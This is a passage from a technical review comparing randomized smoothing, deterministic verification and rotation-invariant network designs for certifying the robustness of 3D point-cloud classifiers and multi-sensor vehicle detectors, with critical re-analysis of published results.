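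Pérez and colleagues also retrained PointNet++ and DGCNN with four kinds of augmentation: rotation about the vertical axis, rotation about three axes, shifts and twists. Each kind improved certification against its own transformation, and training on twists also improved it against rotation. Accuracy on untransformed objects changed by between −0.4 and +1.3 percentage points.

### The same weights under both methods

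The cleanest comparison of smoothing with deterministic proofs uses the same PointNets for both. Pérez and colleagues applied 3DeformRS to the weights that Lorenz and colleagues had published, for rotations of ±3° about the vertical. With 64 points, the certified ratio was 97.8% for 3DeformRS and 93.5% for 3DCertify. With 1,024 points, it was 100% for 3DeformRS and 37.1% for 3DCertify.

The 3DCertify figures here come from runs that did not split the range of angles. When Pérez and colleagues ran 3DCertify's public code on the 64-point network and split the range into 2° pieces, it certified 99% of objects for ±3°, slightly more than 3DeformRS. They also used the code to certify tilts about a single horizontal axis.

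| Range | Certified, x-axis | Certified, y-axis | Time, x-axis | Time, y-axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1° | 98% | 99% | 3.7 hours | 3.9 hours |
| ±5° | 93% | 96% | 16.3 hours | 16.3 hours |
| ±10° | 79% | 84% | 24.8 hours | 24.7 hours |
| ±15° | 54% | 67% | 25.0 hours | 26.0 hours |

These times almost certainly cover the whole set of test objects. A range of ±1° is a single 2° piece, and 3.7 hours over 92 objects is 145 seconds each, not far from the 56 to 119 seconds that Lorenz and colleagues measured. The times level off after ±10°, probably because the software stops working on an object once a piece fails.

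3DeformRS took about 40 seconds per noise level on the same processor, whatever the angle, and 7 seconds on a graphics card. Trying 18 noise levels on the processor takes 12 minutes, which makes 3DeformRS roughly 18 times as fast as 3DCertify at ±1° and 120 times as fast at ±10°. Pérez and colleagues give smaller factors of 3 and 20 because they allow for 100 noise levels. Their abstract gives the factor of 20 for a 3° rotation of 1,024-point clouds, but the calculation in their text uses 64-point clouds and a 10° rotation.

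### The cost of each prediction

A 3DCertify proof takes a long time to compute, but the network still runs only once per object in use, whereas a smoothed classifier has to take a vote over many runs each time. Fischer and colleagues measured 0.57 seconds for an ordinary segmentation of a 2,048-point cloud, 54 seconds for a smoothed one with 1,000 samples, and 497 seconds with 10,000.

Small classifiers are much faster. Chu and colleagues report inference times of 3 to 11 milliseconds per 64-point cloud. These times can't include certification for every transformation, because a taper certificate for ±0.5 needs about 210,000 network runs, which would leave about 50 nanoseconds per run in the reported 10.6 milliseconds. They presumably cover only the vote on a single cloud.

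Prediction can use far fewer samples than certification. Under the standard rule that Fischer and colleagues set out, the classifier counts the votes for the two leading labels and answers only if a fair coin would rarely produce such a lopsided split. At 99.9% confidence, 11 unanimous votes are enough.

The certificate rules out a different majority, but the deployed classifier may still abstain inside the certified range, because a turned object can have a closer vote than the original and closer votes need more samples. In the earlier example, with σ = 10°, "chair" won 950 of 1,000 votes and the certified radius was 14.4°. If the chair arrives turned by 7.2°, the proof guarantees only that "chair" keeps at least 76% of the votes, and about 100 samples will nearly always settle that. At 14.4° the guaranteed share is 50%, and no number of samples is sure to settle the vote.

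### Converting 3DCertify's percentages

Chu and colleagues converted 3DCertify's certified ratios by multiplying them by about 0.846 for 64-point networks and about 0.87 for 1,024-point networks. These factors are probably each network's accuracy on the full test set.

The percentages for the 64-point network suggest that it classified 92 of the 100 test objects correctly. If so, Lorenz and colleagues certified more objects than the converted figures imply. The percentages for other cloud sizes fit totals of 81 correctly classified objects at 16 points, 90 at 128 and 256, and 89 at 512 and 1,024. The 3DeformRS results on the same weights also fit these totals. If these totals are right, the last column of the table is 3DCertify's certified accuracy as measured, using the DeepG3D bounds.

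| Transformation | Range (±) | TPC | 3DCertify, converted | 3DCertify, inferred count out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation about z | 20° | 84.2% | 81.8% | 89 |
| Rotation about z | 60° | 83.8% | 81.0% | 88 |
| Rotation about three axes | 2° | 81.4% | 61.6% | 67 |
| Rotation about three axes | 5° | 69.2% | 49.6% | 54 |
| Shear | 0.03 | 83.4% | 59.8% | 65 |
| Taper | 0.1 | 78.1% | 69.0% | 75 |
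| Taper | 0.2 | 76.5% | 23.9% | 26 |
| Twist | 20° | 83.8% | 20.3% | 22 |
| Rotation about z, then twist | 1°, 20° | 78.9% | 13.8% | 15 |
| Rotation about z, then taper, then twist | 1°, 0.2, 20° | 63.1% | 4.6% | 5 |

The order reverses for rotation about the vertical, where 3DCertify now leads by 4 to 5 points, but this doesn't show that 3DCertify is better there. A network with a true accuracy of about 85% would need some luck to classify 92 of 100 random objects correctly, so the sample was probably easy. The conversion is meant to correct for that, but it assumes that 3DCertify would certify the same share of the objects outside the sample. TPC's percentages come from a different subset, since a figure such as 81.3% is impossible with 100 objects. With a sample of 100, chance alone can shift a figure near 85% by about 7 points either way, and a figure near 50% by about 10.

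Chu and colleagues also compare certified ratios, but their TPC ratio is the share of all objects whose label stays the same, right or wrong, whereas Lorenz and colleagues count only the objects that the network classifies correctly. For twists of ±20°, the TPC ratio is 100% and certified accuracy is 83.8%, so the smoothed classifier consistently mislabels the remaining 16.2% of objects.

### Different ranges, networks and guarantees

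Some of the ranges compared differ in ways their labels don't show, but TPC's figures for wider ranges allow a fair check. For shear, 3DCertify covers a square of ±0.03 in each direction. The square's corners lie 0.042 from the centre, outside TPC's disc of radius 0.03. TPC's disc of radius 0.1 contains the whole square, and TPC still certifies 82.2% over that disc.

For tapering, limits of ±0.2 in 3DCertify's two-parameter formula correspond to a range of −0.2 to 0.22 in TPC's formula. TPC's figure for that slightly wider range must lie between its 76.5% at ±0.2 and its 66.0% at ±0.5, so the choice of formula can't explain the gap between TPC's result and 3DCertify's 26%. At ±0.1, the corresponding range ends at 0.105, which TPC's ±0.2 certificate covers. TPC's 76.5% and 3DCertify's 75 objects are effectively tied there.

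For three axes, the ±5° cube of angles contains TPC's 5° ball of rotations and lies inside its 10° ball, so TPC's figure for the cube is between 69.2% and 78.5%. The table uses 69.2%, which understates TPC's lead.

The networks also differ. TPC's were trained on the transformation being certified, while 3DCertify's were trained only on objects rotated about the vertical axis. The results of Pérez and colleagues help separate the effect of training from that of smoothing, because their ModelNet40 PointNet was also trained only with rotations about that axis. Its average certified radii are still 0.42 for shear and 2.48 radians for twist, far beyond the ranges of 0.03 and 20° at which 3DCertify struggles. Wide shear and twist certificates therefore don't require training on those transformations, at least with 1,024 points.

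For tilts, however, 3DeformRS certifies the same PointNet for only about ±4° per axis on average, while 3DCertify proves ±5° for 54 of the 92 correctly classified objects. Smoothing and deterministic proofs give roughly similar results for networks trained mainly on upright objects, so TPC's lead for rotations about three axes may come largely from its training.

For each object, Pérez and colleagues report the best result from up to 18 noise levels, so their published curves are upper limits on what any one classifier achieves.

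This makes little difference to PointNet's result for rotation about the vertical axis. 3DeformRS uses uniform noise for rotations, and the radius it certifies cannot exceed the noise range, so an average near the maximum means that most objects had their best result with noise over nearly the full circle. One classifier with that noise would do almost as well. The effect could be larger for networks with smaller radii, such as CurveNet at 0.76.

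The higher failure probability from 18 tests can easily be corrected by running each test at 0.1%/18, which would bring the total back to 0.1%. With 1,000 unanimous votes, this lowers the radius for normal noise by about 5%, from 2.46σ to 2.34σ, and the radius for uniform noise by less than 1%. Pérez and colleagues found an average radius of about 0.22 for three-axis rotation at every failure probability they tried, from 1% down to 0.001%, so the correction would barely change their results.

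The difference between 99.9% confidence and a proof has just as little effect on these percentages. A failure probability of 0.1% produces at most 0.1 unjustified certificates on average among 100 objects. The difference matters more for a system that certifies a million scans, where the average could reach 1,000.

### Which gaps remain

For 64-point clouds rotated about the vertical axis, neither smoothing nor the deterministic method has been shown to do better. The differences of 3 to 5 points are within sampling error, and which method comes out ahead depends on the conversion. The same is true of tapering at ±0.1 and of part segmentation. Lorenz and colleagues did not report a result for ±180°, which Chu and colleagues mark as a range to which 3DCertify cannot scale. Certifying that range would take 180 pieces of 2° each, or about four hours per object, three times the work for ±60°.

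The gaps for twist, shear and wider tapers, such as the 60 points for twists of ±20°, are too large for the conversion, the formulas or chance to explain. But 3DCertify apparently handled these ranges without splitting them, and splitting them would probably shrink most of the gaps, perhaps to nothing for shear. Ten pieces would cover the twist in about 13 minutes per object. Four would cover the shear of ±0.03, and each would be smaller than the ±0.02 square for which 3DCertify already certifies 86 of the 92 objects.

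The deterministic method might even be able to handle the triple composition, where the published results are 63.1% for smoothing and 5 objects for the deterministic method. With TPC's one-parameter taper, splitting the taper and the twist into ten pieces each gives 100 combinations, or about two hours of analysis per object. Smoothing has certified far more in published results, but until someone runs these experiments, we can't conclude that the deterministic method is incapable of certifying as much.

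For three axes, 3DCertify had already split its range into 125 pieces, so a lack of splitting can't explain its lower figure. TPC's lead of at least 15 points is probably too large to be chance, but its size depends on how the networks were trained. A deterministic run on a PointNet trained on tilted objects would show how much of the lead is due to smoothing.

Smoothing has its firmest advantage on large point clouds. At 1,024 points and ±3°, 3DeformRS certifies 89 of 89 objects and 3DCertify certifies 33 of 89, with the same weights and apparently the same test objects. Splitting the range into three pieces would help 3DCertify, but it would have to recover 56 objects to match, and the precision it loses in the pooling layer is a separate reason to expect trouble on large clouds. Smoothing also covers PointNet++, DGCNN and CurveNet, for which none of the work discussed here gives a deterministic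 rotation certificate. However, its guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, which must take a vote to classify each object.

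## Networks that are rotation-invariant by construction

A rotation-invariant network h gives the same output for a point cloud X and every rotated copy RX, so h(RX) = h(X). It therefore classifies an object correctly either at every orientation or at none, and its certified accuracy under rotation equals its ordinary accuracy. This guarantee follows from the network's formula and holds for any weights and any number of points. It doesn't require the hours of analysis that 3DCertify needs for a tilted object, or the many network runs that a smoothed classifier needs for every prediction.

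Networks can achieve rotation invariance by using only distances and inner products, by first rotating every cloud into a standard pose, or by using layers whose features rotate with the object.

### Distances and inner products

The points u = (1, 0, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) have inner product 0.6 and are 0.894 apart. A 90° turn about the vertical axis moves them to (0, 1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0), and both numbers stay the same. In general, (Ru)·(Rv) = uᵀRᵀRv = u·v, because RᵀR is the identity for every rotation R. A network whose only inputs are these inner products and distances is therefore rotation-invariant, whatever it computes from them.

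Using only distances and inner products also loses some information. Reflections preserve them too, so the network can't distinguish a left glove from a right one. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) adds that points in such a network can't pass directions to their neighbours.

A recent network of this kind is DiPVNet, which Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) present in *Hierarchical Direction Perception via Atomic Dot-Product Operators for Rotation-Invariant Point Clouds Learning*. It takes the inner product of each point with the offsets to its neighbours. It also describes the whole shape by the quantity |Σⱼ exp(−iΩ·vⱼ)|², averaged over the directions of a frequency vector Ω. For N points and a vector of length r, the average over all directions is

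N + 2·Σ sin(r·d)/(r·d),

where the sum runs over all pairs of points and d is the distance between them. This depends only on distances, so it is exactly invariant. But DiPVNet averages over just 36 directions, which makes this part of the network only approximately invariant. Hu and colleagues checked by experiment that 36 are enough for stable accuracy, which is weaker than a proof.

### A canonical pose from principal axes

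Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a centred cloud is most spread out, then the directions of middle and least spread at right angles to it. These are the eigenvectors of the cloud's covariance matrix. If the object turns, these directions turn with it, so the points' coordinates along them do not change. An ordinary network can then take those coordinates as input.

The difficulty is that an eigenvector has no preferred sign. For example, in a flat, arrow-shaped cloud with points (3, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, 0) and (−1, −1), the squared coordinates add up to 12 along x and 2 along y, so x is the main axis. Both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) describe this axis, but the first puts the point (3, 0) at 3 and the second puts it at −3. In three dimensions, the signs can be combined in eight ways, four of which are rotations and four mirror images. Standard software returns one of the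 four rotations, and *A general framework for rotation invariant point cloud analysis* (2024) notes that the choice varies with the orientation of the input. *ConDor* (2022) gives the example of an airplane that ends up on its back.

The order of the axes can also be ambiguous. Sorting them by spread settles this unless two spreads are equal, in which case the axes themselves are undetermined. For example, the longest axis of a chair may run from the left leg to the top right corner or from the right leg to the top left. Allowing all six orders as well as the signs gives 24 possible poses.

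One remedy is a rule that fixes the signs. For the arrow, the rule could require the sum of the cubed x-coordinates to be positive. That sum is 27 − 3 = 24 when the lone point is at 3, so the rule selects this pose. *Robust Point Cloud Reinforcement Learning via PCA-Based Canonicalization* (2025) fixes two signs with a formula and the third by requiring the transformation to be a rotation, and proves that the resulting pose is invariant. Such a rule still fails when its formula gives zero. The alternative is to run the network on all the poses and average the results, which takes 4 or 24 runs.

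### Layers that turn with the object

An equivariant layer's output rotates when its input rotates. Ordinary layers lack this property, and Lippmann and Hamprecht show why with the ReLU in two dimensions. Rotating (1, 1) by 180° gives (−1, −1), which the ReLU maps to (0, 0). Applying the ReLU before the rotation gives (−1, −1) instead.

Vector Neurons, which Congyue Deng and colleagues introduced in 2021, replace each scalar feature in the network with a three-dimensional vector. A linear layer outputs weighted sums of these vectors, so rotating its inputs rotates its output in the same way. The replacement for the ReLU computes a direction k from the features, keeps a feature q if q·k is at least zero, and otherwise removes the part of q that lies along k.

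In two dimensions, suppose q = (1, −1) and k = (0, 1). Their inner product is −1, so the layer removes the component of q along k and returns (1, 0). Rotating both vectors by 90° gives q = (1, 1) and k = (−1, 0). The inner product is still −1, and the layer returns (0, 1), which is the first output rotated by 90°. The network ends by taking inner products between its vectors, and rotation does not change these.

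Group-convolutional networks are equivariant to a finite set of rotations. Apart from sets built around a single main axis, the largest such set consists of the 60 rotations that leave an icosahedron unchanged. A guarantee for those 60 does not cover other rotations, such as a turn of 5°. Every rotation lies within about 44° of one of the 60, so to cover all rotations, a verifier would still have to handle a much wider range than any published deterministic proof covers for three axes.

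### Accuracy at every orientation

Hu and colleagues compare networks on ModelNet40. They rotate "upright" objects randomly about the vertical axis and the others randomly in three dimensions.

| Network | Source of rotation robustness | Trained and tested upright | Trained upright, tested at any orientation | Trained and tested at any orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | Training only | 85.9% | 19.6% | 74.7% |
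| DGCNN | Training only | 92.2% | 20.6% | 81.1% |
| Pose Selector | Principal-axis poses | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| VN-DGCNN | Vector Neurons | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.2% |
| DiPVNet | Vector Neurons and inner products | 91.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |

On the real scans of ScanObjectNN, DiPVNet reaches 87.5% accuracy and VN-DGCNN 83.5% when trained upright and tested at any orientation. DGCNN drops from 82.8% to 17.7%, and training it on all orientations raises its accuracy only to 71.8%. *Discretizing Group-Convolutional Neural Networks for 3D Geometry in Feature Space* (2026) likewise reports that a network equivariant only to shifts by construction reached about 72% on ModelNet and 50% on ScanObjectNN under random rotations, even after training on random rotations.

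For an exactly invariant network, these figures are also certified accuracies for all rotations. TPC certified 55.5% for rotations of up to 15° about any axis. TPC used 64 points per cloud and Hu and colleagues used 1,024, but a gap of more than 30 percentage points is too large for this difference to be the main cause. Small differences within the table mean much less. For example, rotating the training objects should make almost no difference to VN-DGCNN, yet its accuracy changes by 0.7 percentage points, probably because of a different training run.

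### Poses that jump

A canonical pose can change abruptly when the cloud barely changes. Suppose the rule is to rotate a two-dimensional cloud about its centre until its first point lies on the positive x-axis. Moving that point along the x-axis from just right of the centre to just left of it changes the rotation from 0° to 180°.

*Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) proves that no rule for rotating a three-dimensional cloud of three or more points into a canonical pose can be continuous, so every such rule has jumps. Averaging over several poses with equal weights can leave these jumps in place, so Dym and colleagues use weights that vary continuously with the cloud. For n points, their construction may need up to n(n − 1) poses, which is 4,032 for 64 points and about a million for 1,024.

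Lippmann and Hamprecht describe how the problem arises in practice. A small dent in an almost perfect sphere determines its pose, so moving the dent changes the pose completely even though the shape hardly changes.

In *LexiCan*, Sanchez, Mihajlovic and colleagues (2026) measured such jumps on symmetric molecules. Random shifts of size 10⁻⁸ made the PCA pose jump in 17% of trials. Their method, LexiCan, places the point farthest from the centre on the vertical axis, lists the other points by their angle around it, and uses a fixed sorting rule to decide where the list starts. Its pose never jumped in 64,000 trials with shifts of that size, but with shifts of 0.01 it jumped in 52% of trials, compared with 54% for PCA. Symmetric molecules are a hard case because many have equal spreads along two axes, unlike most chairs.

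The rotation guarantee holds despite a jump, since a cloud and its exactly rotated copy get the same pose. But the jump matters when the object turns and the sensor adds noise, as usually happens outside a benchmark. Chowdhury and colleagues found that all three ways of building in invariance reduce robustness to noise.

### Where the guarantee stops

The proof of invariance assumes exact arithmetic, so it may not hold for a program that rounds. In tests by Sanchez and colleagues, ASUN, an earlier method whose canonical pose is exact in theory, gave noticeably different poses to rotated copies of 43.8% of the symmetric molecules. LexiCan passed the test on all of them, but it treats two lengths as tied if they differ by less than 0.1% of the cloud's radius. A looser tolerance makes the pose less sensitive to noise but more likely to differ between rotated copies. In networks that use only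 inner products, rounding errors are tiny and can change the label only when two classes are almost tied.

Selecting a subset of points inside the network can also break exact invariance, as may have happened with RIConv++. Rescanning the object has the same effect, because the scanner hits slightly different places on its surface.

Partial scans are a bigger limitation. If the scanner tilts a little, it records nearly the same points in new coordinates, and rotation invariance handles this change. But if an object turns in front of the scanner, the scanner records a different side of it, and no rotation maps the old points onto the new ones. The usual rotation test on ScanObjectNN rotates each finished scan, so the 87.5% above does not measure accuracy when the object itself turns.

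Rotation invariance also doesn't cover shear, taper or twist, since all of them change distances between points. For some tasks it is the wrong property to build in. For example, a digit classifier that ignores rotation can't tell a 6 from a 9.

### Adding invariance to a smoothing certificate

In *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022) address rotations combined with small arbitrary shifts of the points, which invariance alone does not cover. They smooth a rotation-invariant network with normal noise on every coordinate. This noise has the same distribution in every direction, so the smoothed classifier is also rotation-invariant.

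Smoothing gives a ball of clouds around X, with radius r = σΦ⁻¹(p) for a winning vote share p, in which the label can't change. Invariance extends the guarantee to every rotated copy of every cloud in that ball. The set of all rotated copies of a cloud is its orbit, so Schuchardt and Günnemann call this the orbit-based certificate. To check a moved cloud X′, one finds the rotation R that brings it closest to X, which a singular value decomposition of a 3 × 3 matrix provides, and tests whether

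‖X′Rᵀ − X‖ < r.

Shifts of the whole cloud work the same way, by subtracting the average displacement.

Suppose a chair has turned by 90° and noise has also moved its points by a total distance of 0.1. The cloud may be more than 20 away from the original, far outside any certified ball. After the rotation that best aligns it with the original, the distance is at most 0.1. With σ = 0.1, a vote share above 84.1% is enough to certify the prediction.

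The rule applies to any certificate for an invariant classifier, including a deterministic one. It requires knowing that the network is invariant but nothing else about its internals, so the paper calls the result "gray-box", between black-box smoothing and white-box analysis of the weights.

The orbit-based rule also helps a little with shear. A shear of 0.1 amounts to a turn of about 2.9° plus a slight stretch, and undoing the turn shortens the sheared cloud's distance to the original by about 29%. For a typical ModelNet40 cloud with evenly spread points, σ = 0.1 and 10,000 unanimous votes, the certified shear would grow from about 0.03 to 0.04. The rule barely helps with twists, because the top and bottom of the object turn in opposite directions.

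### The tight certificate

The worst network that ordinary smoothing has to allow for separates right from wrong answers with a flat cut through the space of clouds, and a flat cut is not rotation-invariant. Schuchardt and Günnemann therefore look for the worst network among the invariant ones only. For each noisy cloud Z, it compares how well Z matches X and X′, averaged over all rotations:

β_X(Z) = ∫ exp(⟨RZ, X⟩/σ²) dR.

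The angle brackets denote the sum of products of matching coordinates. The worst network classifies Z correctly where β_X′(Z)/β_X(Z) is at most a threshold κ, which is determined by the vote share at X. The certificate holds if this network would still be correct more than half the time around X′. For two-dimensional clouds, the integral has a closed form, a Bessel function. In three dimensions, it requires numerical integration over the three Euler angles.

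This is the best possible certificate that uses only the vote share and the invariance. It is identical to the orbit-based certificate for shifts of the whole cloud and strictly stronger for rotations, except when X′ is an exact rotation of X.

The gain can be large in an artificial case. With σ = 0.5, a vote share of 80% and a cloud whose norm (the root sum of squares of its coordinates) is only 0.01, the orbit-based method certifies enlargements that move the points by up to 0.4, and the tight method certifies up to 0.73. But that norm is a fiftieth of the standard deviation of the noise on a single coordinate. ModelNet40 clouds have an average norm of 19.17, and accuracy stays above 50% only when σ is small.

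### Experiments on ModelNet40 and MNIST

Schuchardt and Günnemann tested three invariant classifiers on ModelNet40 and on MNIST handwritten digits converted to flat point clouds. Two centre the cloud, run PointNet or DGCNN on all its PCA poses and average the scores. The third combines the poses with a learned weighting. Sudden pose changes matter less here than in an unsmoothed network, because the vote shares under random noise change gradually even if the underlying network's output jumps.

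In the main experiment, they moved the points of each test object by a total of 0.1 in random directions, then rotated the object by up to 10°. They tested ten such copies per object and angle, with smoothing noise of σ = 0.1. Ordinary smoothing certified almost nothing at 2°, because a rotation of that size moves a typical ModelNet40 cloud by about 0.55 and the certified radius here is at most 0.32. The certified accuracy of both invariance-aware methods barely changed with the angle.

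The tight certificate brought no practical benefit, because the simple orbit-based method certified every sample that the tight one did. Scaling the MNIST digits gave both methods similar certified accuracies, whereas adding invariance to shifts raised the accuracy. For real objects, the orbit-based method therefore provides nearly all the benefit of invariance.

### Tasks whose answer should turn with the input

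When an object rotates, a classifier's label should stay the same, but the predicted forces on a molecule's atoms should rotate with the molecule. If an object's points are reordered, their part labels should be reordered in the same way. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) defines robustness for such tasks. For force prediction, the molecule is slightly perturbed and rotated, and the predicted forces are then rotated back. The model is robust if the result differs from the original prediction by at most a chosen δ for all small perturbations and all rotations.

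They prove that for a model with the same equivariance as the task, this condition is equivalent to ordinary robustness without rotation. A certificate for small shifts then also covers shifts followed by rotations. Smoothing can destroy equivariance, so they work out which combinations of noise and averaging preserve it. For forces, they use centre smoothing, which outputs the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the predictions.

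With 1,000 training samples per molecule, the smoothed DimeNet++ model had average force errors between 0.19 and 0.74 kcal/mol/Å. For atom shifts of up to 2 femtometres in total, the proven bounds on the change in the forces were 2 to 13 times smaller than those errors. Such shifts are about a hundred-thousandth of the distance between bonded atoms. On ModelNet40, PointNet and DGCNN smoothed with σ = 0.2 were both more than 80% accurate, and DGCNN was clearly more robust, but this experiment covers only reordering of the points, not rotation.

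Later work appears to have made little use of the idea. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) smooths an equivariant network that predicts the angle of a rotated digit. The average certified radius is 1.76 times that of an earlier smoothing method, but the certificate treats the network as an ordinary bounded function, without using its equivariance or even the fact that −180° and 180° are the same angle.

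Deterministic verification also lags behind. In 2023, Schuchardt and colleagues noted that specialised verifiers for point clouds existed only for PointNet and that none could handle networks with continuous symmetries such as rotation. A verifier for an invariant network would only have to handle noise, so it would not need to split the three rotation angles into thousands of pieces. To handle the noise, however, it would have to bound an eigenvector calculation or the products inside equivariant layers.

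## Certificates for simulated driving systems

The classifiers in the earlier sections label one object at a time. A self-driving car's perception system has to find the other vehicles in a street scene, usually from a camera image and a laser scan, and draw a three-dimensional box around each. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first certificates against the movement of another vehicle for systems that combine both sensors.

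The certificates cover the car directly ahead when it either turns by any angle within ±30° about the vertical axis or stands at any distance between 10 and 15 metres. Either change alters both the image and the scan. In the 2025 conference version, Huang, Chu and colleagues chose 30° because cars changing lanes usually turn less than that. They stopped at 15 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in about a second, because every detector they tested gets much worse at that distance.

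### Confidence and overlap

A detector returns boxes, each with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. COMMIT's detection certificate guarantees that the confidence stays above a threshold, usually 0.8, over the whole range of angles or distances. Its overlap certificate guarantees a minimum intersection over union (IoU) between the predicted box and the true box. IoU is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover.

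The detection certificate doesn't guarantee that the detector puts the vehicle in the right place, because the algorithm takes the highest score of any box labelled "vehicle" without checking where the box is. A detector that confidently places the car three metres too far to the left still passes.

### Median smoothing with two kinds of noise

A detector outputs numbers, so COMMIT cannot take a majority vote over labels. It uses median smoothing, which Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues developed for image detectors in 2020. This method runs the detector on many noisy copies of the input and returns the median of each output. The noise is normal and independent for every pixel value and point coordinate, with standard deviation σx for the image and σp for the scan.

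As in TPC's certificate for tapering, a grid covers the range of motion. COMMIT cuts the rotation into 600 steps of 0.1° and the distance into 500 steps of one centimetre, and takes 1,000 noisy samples at the start of each step. Let Mx and Mp be the largest ℓ2 distances that the image and the scan can be from the nearest grid scene. The median confidence anywhere in the range is then at least as high as the lowest value, over all grid scenes, of the confidence at percentile

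q = Φ(−√(Mx²/σx² + Mp²/σp²)).

For rotation, both standard deviations are 0.25. If Mx is 0.15 and Mp is 0.20, the root is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, and q is 15.9%. The smoothed confidence is therefore at least 0.8 for every angle if at least 84.1% of the noisy copies score 0.8 or more in every grid scene.

The 15.9th percentile of 1,000 scores would be about the 159th lowest. To allow for sampling error with 95% confidence over all 600 steps together, COMMIT uses about the 117th lowest instead. If both distances double, q falls to 2.3% and the rank to about the 7th. Once the root exceeds about 2.35, even the lowest of the 1,000 scores is not a safe bound, and the certificate fails. With σ = 0.25, the certificate therefore allows the image and the scan together to move by at most 0.59 in one step.

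The printed pseudocode, probably because of a misprint, takes these ranks from the wrong end of the binomial distribution, which would make the bounds too optimistic. Even if the software is correct, 95% confidence is much weaker than TPC's 99.9% and allows, on average, up to three unjustified certificates among 62 certified scenes.

### Why the certified overlap is low

A box has seven parameters: three for its centre, three for its size and one for its heading. COMMIT smooths each parameter separately and calculates lower and upper bounds for it. It then draws the smallest convex outline around all the footprints these bounds allow, and treats all the area inside this outline but outside the true footprint as lost overlap.

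Suppose a car is 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, and the predicted box can be wrong only by being up to 0.5 metres too far forward or back. The outline of all possible boxes is 5.5 metres long, so 1.8 of its 9.9 square metres lie outside the car's true footprint of 8.1 square metres. COMMIT's lower bound on the shared area is 6.3 square metres, which gives an IoU of 6.3/9.9 = 0.64. But a single box can stick out at only one end, so the shared area is at least 7.2 square metres and the IoU is at least 0.80. In this example, COMMIT can certify an IoU of 0.5 only if the position error is at most 0.75 metres, although the IoU would still be 0.5 with an error of 1.5 metres.

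The overlap certificate also needs 14 bounds per step, two for each parameter. The printed algorithm divides the 5% error allowance among the steps but not among the 14 bounds within each step, so the guaranteed confidence is below 95%.

### Results in the simulator

Huang and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained the detectors on 3,500 frames from one simulated town and certified them in 62 scenes in the same town. The scenes vary in car colour and in whether they include buildings and pedestrians, but they use only 15 places, and 40 of the scenes use the same four.

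The 2024 version covers four detectors. MonoCon uses only the camera, and SECOND uses only the laser scan. CLOCs runs a camera detector and a laser detector separately and combines the boxes they propose, while FocalsConv feeds image features into a laser network. Each cell in the table gives the share of scenes certified for ±30°, followed by the share in which the smoothed detector withstood an attack that tried 6,000 angles.

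| Detector | Confidence 0.2 | Confidence 0.5 | Confidence 0.8 | IoU 0.3 | IoU 0.5 | IoU 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | 91.9% / 96.8% | 91.9% / 96.8% | 75.8% / 80.6% | 0% / 79.0% | 0% / 3.2% | 0% / 0% |
| SECOND | 100% / 100% | 62.9% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 11.3% / 54.8% | 0% / 54.8% | 0% / 0% |
| CLOCs | 98.4% / 98.4% | 67.7% / 69.4% | 50.0% / 50.0% | 98.4% / 98.4% | 53.2% / 98.4% | 0% / 67.7% |
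| FocalsConv | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The paper's introduction highlights 100% certified detection and 53.23% certified IoU under rotation, but these figures belong to different detectors. FocalsConv reaches 100% certified detection but has no certified overlap, and the attack always pushed its IoU below 0.5. CLOCs reaches 53.23% certified IoU but only 50% certified detection. No detector in the table has a high certified rate for both at the usual thresholds.

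The certified and attacked figures for confidence are mostly close, so those bounds are nearly tight. The figures for overlap are much further apart. At an IoU of 0.5, CLOCs withstood the attack in 61 scenes but was certified for 33. The loose calculation of the shared area probably accounts for part of this gap.

The confidence threshold also affects the ranking. SECOND is certified for none of the 62 scenes at a threshold of 0.8 but for all of them at 0.2. Networks can give the same evidence different confidence scores, so a ranking at a fixed threshold partly reflects these differences.

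SECOND also appears to beat CLOCs on overlap for narrower rotations. For ±20°, the main table lists a certified IoU of 0.5 for SECOND in all 62 scenes and for CLOCs in 43. But an appendix table on sampling strategies lists 0% for SECOND on 15 of the same scenes, so one of the two tables must be wrong.

Smoothing can help or harm. For ±20°, the attack never pushed the confidence of the unsmoothed CLOCs below 0.8, but it pushed that of the smoothed version below 0.8 in half the scenes. For ±30°, confidence stayed at 0.8 or above in only 3.2% of scenes without smoothing and in 50% with it. Doubling the noise to σ = 0.5 raised the certified detection rate of CLOCs for ±30° from 50% to 79%.

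The 2025 version adds MVX-Net, which also merges image features into a laser network. The next table gives the certified shares when the distance to the car changes.

| Detector | Confidence 0.8, 10–11 m | Confidence 0.8, 10–15 m | IoU 0.5, 10–11 m | IoU 0.5, 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | 64.5% | 27.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
| SECOND | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | 67.7% | 61.3% | 79.0% | 48.4% |
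| FocalsConv | 54.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MVX-Net | 100% | 85.5% | 0% | 0% |

Huang and colleagues rank CLOCs first for both detection and overlap, but MVX-Net leads on detection in their table. They list MVX-Net's certified detection rate for rotations of ±30° as 99.71%, which can't be right. No whole number of scenes out of 62 gives that percentage, and a certified rate can't exceed the rate under attack, which was 93.55%.

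CLOCs is the only detector with a certified IoU of 0.5 over the full range of either motion. This is weak evidence for combining finished boxes rather than merging features inside the network, because only CLOCs combines boxes and the other two detectors merge features. MVX-Net kept an IoU of 0.5 under attack in every scene, for both motions, so its lack of overlap certificates may be due to the certification method rather than the detector.

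### Turning a car and turning its points

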